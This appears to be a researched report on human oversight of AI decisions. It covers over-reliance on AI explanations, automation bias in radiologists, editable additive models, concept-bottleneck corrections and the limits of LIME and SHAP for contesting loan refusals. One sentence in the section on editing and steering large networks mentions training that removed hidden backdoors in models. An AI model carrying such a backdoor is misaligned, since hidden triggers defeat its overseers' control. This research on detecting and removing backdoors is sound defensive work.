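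Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a kind of help that avoids this trade-off. They paid people online to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker judged about 60% of these correctly, while people without help judged about 69% correctly.

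Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. People who saw everything except its confidence score were 86% accurate when its verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, even though the screen warned them that it could be incorrect. People who saw only the search results and quotations improved when the fact-checker was right and did no worse when it was wrong. The evidence about the sentence helped people, but the fact-checker's reasoning about that evidence misled them.

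The benefit didn't last when Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice. Their accuracy without help on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made people less accurate than they were without help.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used harder and more varied questions, including graduate-level science, long texts and conversations in which someone might be lying. On questions where the AI had low confidence, participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. Wrong suggestions did not lower accuracy overall, but they sometimes distracted people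 from careful reasoning, especially on tedious questions where accepting an answer saved work. People also tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports opposite results for two kinds of problem. The first was a set of visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven participants solved 37.0% of them alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. In a larger experiment with the same kind of puzzle, people who read written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

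The second kind of problem came from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks people to reason about short written arguments. On these problems, written explanations from the AI helped a great deal, and more than explanations by human experts did.

The table shows how often people gave the correct answer, separating cases in which the AI was right from cases in which it was wrong. It includes *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in which readers of X-ray images gave their own reading before seeing the AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it.

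| Experiment | Comparison | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, fact-checking | No help, then search results and quotations | 71.3% to 79.3% | 61.5% to 64.0% (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues, hard questions | No help, then two suggested answers with explanations | Up 17.4 points | Up 5.3 points (not significant) |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | AI's answer alone, then with its written explanation | 62.5% to 89.2% | 27.5% to 47.5% |
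| X-ray reading | Own reading, then AI decision and heatmap | Up 13.4 points | Down 4.8 points |

The LSAT result is the strongest support in the table for the idea that explanations improve oversight. People corrected more wrong answers and overrode right ones less often (10.8% of the time, down from 37.5%). A reviewer needs to do both for her overrides to do more good than harm. But people still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes, and each group had only 20 people.

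An explanation can also be too convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who read neutral explanations, but lower among those who read explanations designed to persuade. This comparison was exploratory, so the result is only suggestive.

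### Doctors and automation bias

Trained professionals also follow bad advice. Researchers call this automation bias, a tendency first described in aviation to accept an automated system's recommendations and disregard evidence against them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested a grade for each image on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

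Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In the X-ray experiment, wrong AI feedback also affected less experienced participants more, lowering students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the fall for all participants together.

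It is harder to say whether explanations protect doctors from the AI's mistakes. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed 34 studies that measured effects on decisions, and 23 of them reported better diagnostic performance. That looks much more favourable than Haag's average, but some of the improvement came from the AI's advice as a whole, not just the explanations. In one study, doctors' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, but this comparison doesn't show how much the explanations added. Counting favourable studies also doesn't show how large the effect was or what happened when the AI was wrong.

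*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies with clinicians, found more mixed results. Explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced trust in error-prone ones. But explanations sometimes made clinicians more willing to accept incorrect advice. Individual clinicians also often could not tell which recommendations to trust.

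In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases first alone, then after seeing a language model's answer, and finally after seeing its reasoning. When the answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than the first and sometimes worse. Seeing the reasoning did not correct this. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 6 to almost 5,900, but there was no sign that physicians used the reasoning to find the fault.

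### When an explanation is cheap to check

Explanations are easier to check for the LSAT questions than for the visual puzzles. An LSAT question includes the whole argument, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. To check a written account of a visual pattern, she may have to solve the puzzle again, in which case the account is no help to her.

Fok and Weld's account of when explanations help centres on verification. Jain and colleagues note that people who over-rely on advice by accepting it without checking may be making a reasonable trade between the effort of checking and the chance of finding a mistake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check independently.

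Suppose the letter about the café owner's audit lists, as one reason, deductions above 40% of income. An inspector can check that with one division. If the letter instead cites "an unusual pattern of deposits for this sector", the inspector would need the deposits, figures for other cafés and perhaps an hour. Both reasons are in plain language, but only the first is likely to help the inspector catch a mistake in an ordinary working day.

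Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a system designed to make checking easy. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. Attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in each debt case, and the files average about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out the judgment and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

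One assistant uses a language model to recommend whether a case meets each requirement. It supports each recommendation with quotations or tables, and the reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without it got right.

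Errors fell most when students had to search many pages for a fact but could confirm it at a glance once they found it. Students made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt, 48% fewer about the debtor's address and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment. They made only 5% fewer errors about whether the amount requested matched the original complaint.

The trial doesn't show how much the citations contributed, because the comparison group had no AI help. It also contained few defects. Students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 requests that did not match the complaint, while students without it caught 11. Assisted students caught 12 of the 19 faulty addresses, and the others caught 13.

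An explanation must also contain something the reviewer doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts. Explanations did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost nothing to what people could see for themselves.

Citations make an AI system's answer easier to check, but they help only if people read them critically, because they can also make an answer look as though someone has already checked it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied experienced trivia players who worked in teams with AI systems. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players also tended to choose explanations that quoted or repeated words from the question,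 even though coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question were better signs of a correct answer.

### Answering first

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they see the advice, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. A common version requires people to record their own answer first. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that cognitive forcing can work. The third apartment experiment fits that finding, because people who had already priced the apartments no longer did worse with a clear model. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate before or after seeing the advice, so the evidence comes from comparing separate experiments.

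The trivia teams also agreed on an answer first, then saw suggestions from two AI systems, with explanations and confidence scores, and made a final choice. When their own answer was right, they gave it up for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for an AI system picked at random.

These players knew their subject, but they relied on the AI much more when they didn't know the answer. In about half of the cases, they had no answer or little confidence in one, and they then adopted an AI suggestion 96.3% of the time. The suggestion was right in 73.4% of those cases. Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion protects people who have an answer of their own, but an inspector with only a score to go on would have to guess.

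Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't always protect people from its mistakes. Wrong AI decisions made the X-ray readers less accurate even though they had already committed to an answer, as had the physicians in the study of rare blood diseases. A first answer can also make people stubborn. When one AI system agreed with a trivia team's wrong answer and another offered the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

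People therefore need a fair idea of how good their own answers are. *Knowing (Not) to Know* suggests that explaining how a model works can help. In two experiments, domain experts made repeated predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. They received the explanation before the cases, when they had no particular output to accept or reject. This may be why it did not distract them, whereas the weights on the screen seem to have distracted people pricing apartments.

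### How far the experiments carry over to real work

Most of the participants were lay people doing unfamiliar tasks for small sums. The first apartment experiment paid everyone $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so participants had little reason to take their time over each estimate. A loan officer or judge would usually know the subject better and care more about the result. The mammogram experiment suggests that expertise reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it, and the trivia experiment suggests that experts can resist bad advice when they know the answer. Neither experiment measured how tired officials behave after years of using the same system.

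Errors were also unusually frequent in the experiments. The AI was wrong on 40% of the questions in the main experiments by Cohen and colleagues, and on 12 of the last 40 mammograms. If a deployed system errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer may see dozens of correct outputs before a wrong one, and each correct output gives her another reason to stop checking.

People do adjust to the errors they have seen, but perhaps not by enough. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten drawing tasks. The participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents for a successful drawing. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool had gone on succeeding at the rate they had seen, a try would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so its value fell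 by 20 cents while bids fell by only 6. (The comparison is rough, because people had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could do it well.)

Time pressure could change the results in either direction. The law students had ten minutes for each case, while the court's attorneys have about four, though they also have far more practice. With less time, reviewers without help would probably miss more defects, which would make the assistant more valuable. But reviewers with the assistant might stop opening the citations and rely only on its recommendation.

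## Does understanding a model let people change it?

An override takes one café owner off the audit list, but a modification to the model changes what happens to everyone with a similar return. Whoever modifies the model needs to know which other decisions will change, and this is easy to find out when the model is a short points list.

Suppose the tax authority decides its list is too hard on cash businesses and cuts the score for cash income from two points to one. The list has four yes-or-no items, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 kinds of return, and an official can check them all in a few minutes. Two kinds are no longer audited. One is the café owner's, with high deductions and cash income, as the authority intended. The other is from a cash business owner who bought property while his income was falling and then filed late. The authority didn't mean to stop auditing this second kind, which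 looks a lot like undeclared income.

The authority now has spare auditors. If it gives them work by lowering the threshold from five points to four, it will audit both kinds of return again, and it will also start auditing people with high deductions who filed late, even if they never handle cash.

| Kind of return | Cash worth 2, audit at 5 | Cash worth 1, audit at 5 | Cash worth 1, audit at 4 |
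|---|---|---|---|
| High deductions, cash | 5: audit | 4: no audit | 4: audit |
| Cash, property purchase, late | 5: audit | 4: no audit | 4: audit |
| High deductions, late | 4: no audit | 4: no audit | 4: audit |
| High deductions, cash, late | 6: audit | 5: audit | 5: audit |

The other twelve kinds get the same result under all three versions. Together, the two changes have removed no cash businesses from the authority's list and have added a new group to it. An official could predict this by working through the combinations, but not by reading the weight for cash income alone.

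### Additive models and the pneumonia case

A points list is crude, because deductions of 41% of income score the same as deductions of 90%. A generalised additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, x₁ might be a patient's age, and f₁ is a curve showing how much each age adds to or subtracts from the score. A doctor can plot every curve, read off her patient's value on each, and add these values to β₀. Because the score is a sum of separate terms, she can also change one curve without changing the others. Modellers sometimes add terms for a few pairs of features and plot each pair as a heat map.

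The best-known use of such a model goes back to a mid-1990s research project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method. In one dataset, given one patient who died and one who survived, the network assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a kind of weighted sum.

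Another method in the same project produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had been saving them.

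The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it. They could retrain without asthmatic patients, drop the asthma feature, or change the recorded outcomes for asthmatics. They still abandoned the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was safe. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that people could change.

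Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. It was slightly more accurate than the opaque methods they compared it with. It showed the asthma effect and two others that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a 2017 talk by Caruana, suggests that the old network had probably also learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them. Repairing the network for asthma alone would have left those patterns in place.

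*GAM Changer* (2021) describes an editing tool that lets a doctor repair the model in a few clicks by changing the asthma score from −0.2 to 0, which removes its effect. The model turns a total score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). For a patient with asthma whose other terms add up to −2.2, the edit raises the predicted risk of death from 8.3% to 10%.

Zero may not be the right value, because it treats asthmatics as average patients, although they would be at higher risk without intensive care. A doctor might therefore prefer to draw a positive value. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, suggest adding a feature for whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist and retraining the model. The retrained model would probably associate the lower risk with the specialist's care and asthma with higher risk. An insurer,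 however, might prefer the original model. In his 2022 slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls it correct for actuarial use, since an insurer wants to predict what will happen to asthmatics under the care they actually get.

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, edited the same model with a physician and found that the predicted risk plunged once patients passed 100, to about the level of people decades younger. The drop might reflect good genes, or just the small number of patients that old. Without firm evidence that centenarians were safer, the physician feared that the model would deprive them of care, so the team gave them the same predicted risk as slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in their sample and added two false alarms. The 28 were disproportionately women, because women live longer.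 The tool shows side effects like this one while the user edits.

People who can read a curve may still disagree about what to do with it. Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a worse score than applicants with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people without debt may have no experience of repaying any. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one of them because he did not want to punish people for having no debt. Another kept it, and another would not have changed it without asking a finance expert.

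### How a removed effect comes back

Deleting the asthma term from a finished model is different from deleting asthma from the data and retraining, because retraining lets the model capture the same effect through other features.

Suppose the hospital also records who uses an inhaler, and that inhaler use makes no difference to the prediction once the model has the asthma feature. If 90% of inhaler users have asthma and 5% of other patients do, a weighted sum retrained without the asthma feature will give inhaler use a weight of about

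−0.2 × (0.90 − 0.05) = −0.17

For patients with inhalers, another feature restores nearly the whole reduction. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) show the same thing in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*. When they refitted a model without the feature "sex", its predictions stayed the same because "hours" carried the effect. Removing the sex component after training instead eliminated its direct effect.

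Editing the finished model is therefore safer, but it can miss part of an effect. Training might have split the original effect, giving −0.1 to asthma and −0.1 to inhaler use. Patients who have both would get the same predictions as without the split, but a doctor who zeroed the asthma term would remove only half the effect.

When features are closely related, the data may not show how to divide an effect among them. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated artificial data in which three inputs directly affected the outcome. They then swapped one of the three for a related input that had no direct effect. The typical error rose only slightly, from 0.528 to 0.539, but the new model had different curves and so gave a different account of which inputs mattered. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several good models instead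 of one. Someone editing a model also has reason to look at related curves together, and to check afterwards how predictions changed for the people the edit was meant to affect.

### Correcting a concept

Additive models need inputs that already mean something, such as age or asthma. An X-ray model's input is a grid of pixels, and a curve for the brightness of one pixel would not help a radiologist. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea of splitting such a model into two stages. The first turns the image into scores for concepts that people have named in advance, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. The second predicts disease severity from those scores alone. If the radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that score, and the second stage recalculates the severity.

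As this report uses the terms, this correction is closer to an override than to a modification, because the concept stage is unchanged and may make the same mistake on the next X-ray. But the radiologist can correct the part she knows about and leave the rest to the model, so she no longer has to replace the whole diagnosis with her own.

Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays, using ten concepts to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. Correcting just two concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. In a second test, which sorted photographs into 200 species of bird, accuracy improved greatly only after corrections to several groups of concepts. In both tests, the researchers simulated the radiologists or birdwatchers by filling in the recorded true values, so the corrections were never wrong.

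Koh and colleagues also had less encouraging results. In one version, trained mostly for the accuracy of the final grade, putting in the true concepts made the error slightly worse. When they replaced the final stage with a simple weighted sum, which is easier to read, corrections helped less, and they could not say why.

Later research has mostly blamed harmful corrections on leakage. A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or a no. After training, 0.91 and 0.97 can both mean "bone spur" but also give the final stage different information about the knee. When the radiologist sets the score to exactly 1, she confirms the bone spur but erases that extra information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) attributes leakage to scores that can carry more detail than the human labels and to lists of concepts that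 leave out something the task requires. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that leakage undermines both the explanation and the correction.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simple way to detect leakage by comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts alone. If the true concepts allow at most 80% and the model reaches 86%, the extra six points must come from information that the concept names do not cover.

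*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues in response that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model whose list lacks "scales", for example, will struggle to recognise reptiles unless it gets that information some other way. On this view, leakage is harmless if corrections still work, and developers can help keep them working by training the model to perform well when every concept has its true value.

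A reviewer seldom has time to correct every concept. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of correcting only some of them. Using bird photographs and lists of 50 concepts, they corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, the fully corrected model did slightly better than the uncorrected one. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the model did worse, on average, at one or more points than it did with no corrections. Adding a training penalty for any correction that increased the error reduced this share to 51.4% and made the worst setbacks much smaller. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%.

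Verghese and colleagues suggest that training fits the final stage to the concept stage's usual mistakes. Correcting one mistake and leaving the others can then give the final stage a combination of concepts unlike any in the training data. A reviewer who correctly fixes two of fifty concepts may therefore make the result worse.

### Editing and steering large networks

A large language model has no ready-made list of concepts, so anyone who wants to use an understanding of the model to change its behaviour must first find the part responsible. One common method is to run the model on two inputs that differ in a single respect, copy some of the internal values (activations) from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, those activations probably matter for the behaviour.

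Researchers can then edit or steer the model. Editing alters the weights, so the change is permanent. Steering shifts the activations in a chosen direction each time the model runs, without altering the weights.

Suppose a tax authority's chatbot keeps quoting last year's personal allowance. An engineer might edit the weights that link the allowance to the old figure. After a precise edit, the chatbot would give the new figure however a taxpayer phrased the question, use it in calculations, and answer questions about other allowances as before. If other answers changed, the engineer probably altered a part of the network that has several functions. The radiologist has the same problem when one concept score carries two kinds of information.

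In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues, who support the field, review how well such methods work. They call targeted repairs of this kind "not yet fully practical" and cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for controlling language models, on which ordinary prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) often beat methods based on the model's internals. Prompting the chatbot would mean putting the new allowance in its instructions, and fine-tuning it would mean training it on some examples.

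Researchers have also tended to test these methods in easier conditions than real use. Many studies use small models, and many examine how a model produces a single next word, while users want whole answers. Studies also often omit comparisons with simpler methods. In 2025, a workshop on making interpretability useful in practice received papers from across the field, and for 21.8% of them, at least one reviewer complained that the paper did not lead to enough action.

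Interpretability research has also helped people change models. Stephen Casper and colleagues used findings about how models represent concepts to design a form of training that disturbs those representations, and it removed hidden backdoors. Another group used interpretability research to develop an efficient fine-tuning method. In both cases, though, the research led to a better way of training the model, and the training made the change.

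### Retraining without understanding

Developers routinely change opaque models without understanding them. If the tax authority's learned model keeps flagging businesses that have had a fire, its programmers can collect a few thousand such returns, record the correct outcome for each, and continue training. The training algorithm adjusts the weights as it did originally, and nobody needs to know which weights changed or why. Orgad and colleagues write that developers still align AI systems with human intentions mainly through fine-tuning and the choice of training data.

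Retraining is expensive, and it can introduce new faults while removing old ones. The programmers can look for new faults by running the old and new models on the same past returns and listing every decision that changes, much as the official did with her points list. She checked all sixteen kinds of return, but the programmers can test only the returns they have or think to make up. The learned model takes two thousand items about each taxpayer, and even if every item were a yes or no, there would be about 10⁶⁰² possible returns.

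The pneumonia researchers could have tested the network for the asthma problem by changing "asthma" from yes to no in patients' records and comparing the predictions. That test works for any pattern somebody already suspects. In the readable model, however, they found patterns that nobody had suspected. Skill at retraining would not have helped them correct patterns they didn't know about.

Developers can sometimes improve a model by understanding its training data, even if they can't follow how the model works. Influence functions estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model's performance, and developers can use them to find and remove mislabelled examples. Orgad and colleagues describe a 2025 robotics study in which developers used the technique to discard harmful demonstrations and got the best results yet with a third of the original data.

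### Who may edit

A readable model is of little use to someone who has no access to it. The tool that Wang and colleagues built requires the model's weights and a sample of records to test the edits on. The vendor normally has the weights, and an agency that runs the model on its own computers may have them too, if its contract allows. An agency that sends its cases to the vendor's server and gets back scores does not have them, so it would have to ask the vendor for any change, even to a four-line points list. The courts that use COMPAS are in much the same position, since its formula is fairly simple but secret.

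Most methods for editing and steering neural networks also need the weights, and companies often keep the weights of their most powerful models private. But an agency that uses such a model through the company's website or software can usually change how it answers by writing standing instructions for it. An agency may therefore have more control over a language model that nobody understands than over a simple formula that someone else owns.

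Reviewers seldom have the right to edit a model, and the sessions that Wang and colleagues describe show different ways organisations might assign that right. For a model that predicted sepsis in children, a physician made all the edits while three researchers watched and discussed them. For the pneumonia model, a machine-learning researcher made the edits after discussing them with a physician. At one data scientist's company, a legal compliance team decided which features a model could use.

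Another data scientist worried that an editing tool would let people "just add whatever relationship they want". The tool records each edit and lets users explain or undo it. Wang and colleagues admit that these features would not stop someone who set out to manipulate the predictions.

There is also a good reason not to let a tax inspector change the points list by herself. She sees only the returns that the list flags. If she cut the score for cash income because it flagged too many honest café owners, she would never see the property buyer whose return was no longer flagged as a result. She can, however, record her reason each time she overrides a flag. If inspectors keep overriding flags on the same kind of return for the same reason, the people allowed to edit the list will know which weight to check first.

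## Can explanations open a non-interpretable system to human oversight?

An agency that cannot understand its model but does not want to replace it can add post-hoc explanations, like the letter about the café owner's 0.83. LIME and SHAP are probably the best-known methods for producing them, and a refused loan shows how they work.

Suppose a bank's learned model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 0.70 or more. A delivery driver scores 0.45. His debts come to 60% of his income, and he started his job eight months ago. A loan officer can override the model and wants to know whether she should.

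### How LIME and SHAP explain one decision

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a model's output without looking inside the model. It builds a local surrogate, a short weighted sum that imitates the model for cases close to the driver's. The program works in five steps:

1. It describes the case by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text, the patches of a photograph or the entries on a loan application.
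2. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, with some parts changed or removed.
3. It runs the bank's model on every copy and records the scores.
4. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weights fall. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original, and one at distance 2σ counts less than 2%.
5. It fits a weighted sum to the scores, using only a handful of the parts. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

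Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of explanation can fail. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole image. If the model's scores are highly nonlinear even among close copies of an input, no simple sum will match them. The program can at least measure how well the sum fits and show the result to the reviewer.

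SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the gap between the model's average score and the applicant's own score among the entries on the form. Suppose the average is 0.75 and the driver's score is 0.45, a gap of −0.30, and the form has only two entries, debt and time in the job. The model's average score is 0.65 for applicants with his debt and 0.71 for applicants with his time in the job. The effect of each entry depends on which one is added first, so SHAP averages its effect over every possible order.

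| Order | Effect of debt | Effect of time in job |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 0.75 to 0.65: −0.10 | 0.65 to 0.45: −0.20 |
| Job first | 0.71 to 0.45: −0.26 | 0.75 to 0.71: −0.04 |
| Average | −0.18 | −0.12 |

The two averages add up to the gap of −0.30. Ten entries would have 3,628,800 possible orders, so in practice programs estimate the averages. Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of sharing out a score meets three conditions: the shares add up to the model's actual output, a missing entry gets no share, and an entry's share never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

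The loan officer now knows that both entries brought the score below average, and that debt lowered it more. She does not know whether the driver's debts are really 60% of his income, or whether debts of that size make people default as often as the model implies. If his true chance of repaying were 0.90, the table would look the same, because every number in it comes from the model.

Even the −0.18 is easy to misread. Suppose a clerk entered somebody else's debts on the form. If the officer adds 0.18 back to the score, she gets 0.63 and still refuses the loan. But the model's average score without any information about debt is 0.71, which would be enough for approval. To find out how the mistake affected the score, she has to correct the entry and run the model again.

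The shares also depend on the other applicants. In a plain weighted sum, an entry's share is its weight times its difference from the average. If the model subtracts 0.006 for each percentage point of debt and the average applicant owes 30% of income, the driver's share for debt is −0.006 × (60 − 30) = −0.18. If the average applicant also owed 60%, this share would be zero, although the model would still subtract 0.006 for each point.

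Explanations can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it labeled 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were about atheism. This is a good reason to retrain or withdraw the program, but not to overturn its label on any particular post, since it was usually right about posts from that collection.

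### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that explanations in general cannot justify overturning a decision. They distinguish contesting a decision from "recourse", which means telling a rejected applicant what to change, such as paying off a loan, so that the bank will approve him next time. Recourse assumes that the refusal was right. Someone who contests a refusal believes it was wrong and needs evidence of that.

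They measure decisions against the bank's own aims. The refusal was a mistake if the driver would have repaid, but nobody can observe that in advance. So they also count it as a mistake if his true details make repayment likely enough to pass the bank's threshold.

Explanations seem to help when they clash with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records and looked for the refused applicant who came closest to approval. This person had asked for 1,344, and the tree would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight, as if asking for more money made someone a safer borrower. An applicant who saw this might well take it as proof that the refusal was wrong.

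It proves only that the tree is wrong about something nearby. In a simplified version of their counterexample, each applicant has a single feature, his probability of repaying the loan. The bank should lend to everyone above 0.50, but its model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses an applicant at 0.20 and approves another at 0.26. The refused applicant complains, correctly, that two such similar people should get the same answer. But neither should get a loan, so the model's mistake was approving the other applicant.

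Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer. The proofs assume that the common-sense expectation is correct, but often it isn't. For example, a bank may properly refuse a 17-year-old and lend to an almost identical 18-year-old. Freiesleben and colleagues offer no proof about SHAP itself, though in a footnote they reject a related method because it depends on the model's predictions for people very unlike the applicant.

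The argument is sound as a claim about proof, but a reviewer can also use weaker evidence. Suppose 10% of a bank's refusals are wrong, and the explanation looks absurd for 60% of the wrong refusals and 20% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 refusals, 240 have absurd explanations, and 60 of those are wrong. Overturning all 240 would create 180 errors to fix 60. But the reviewer can check those files first, because one in four of them is wrong, compared with one in ten overall. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point, though they consider it a very weak signal because most models have errors somewhere. The strength of the signal will vary between models, and a bank could estimate it by checking a sample of refusals.

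The answer also depends on what "contesting" requires. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a lower bar, which is that a person has enough information to form a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. The applicant who missed out by 38 could probably meet it, but he might not know how to interpret the information. The paper mentions Grote and Paulo's argument that people need both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret such explanations correctly.

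*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) takes a harder line, arguing that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation that a different system built, and that small changes in the input can change the explanation. The paper goes too far in denying any formal relationship between explanation and model, since exact SHAP values must add up to the model's score. But many different models could produce the same −0.18 and −0.12, so the driver could refute the reasoning he reads into those numbers without addressing the reasoning that led the system to refuse him.

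Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. None of them requires anyone to understand the model.

One is disagreement between equally good models. The bank could train a hundred models on the same data, varying arbitrary choices such as the random starting values. If 60 of them refuse the driver and 40 approve him, at least 40 are wrong about him. He can fairly object that his refusal depended on which model the bank happened to pick. But the disagreement doesn't show that he deserves the loan, and a hundred models that agree may all have learned the same fault from the data.

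A mistake in the file can also give the driver grounds to contest the refusal. If he proves that the debts belong to someone else, and the model approves him with the correct figure, the bank cannot defend the refusal without doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data about themselves and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

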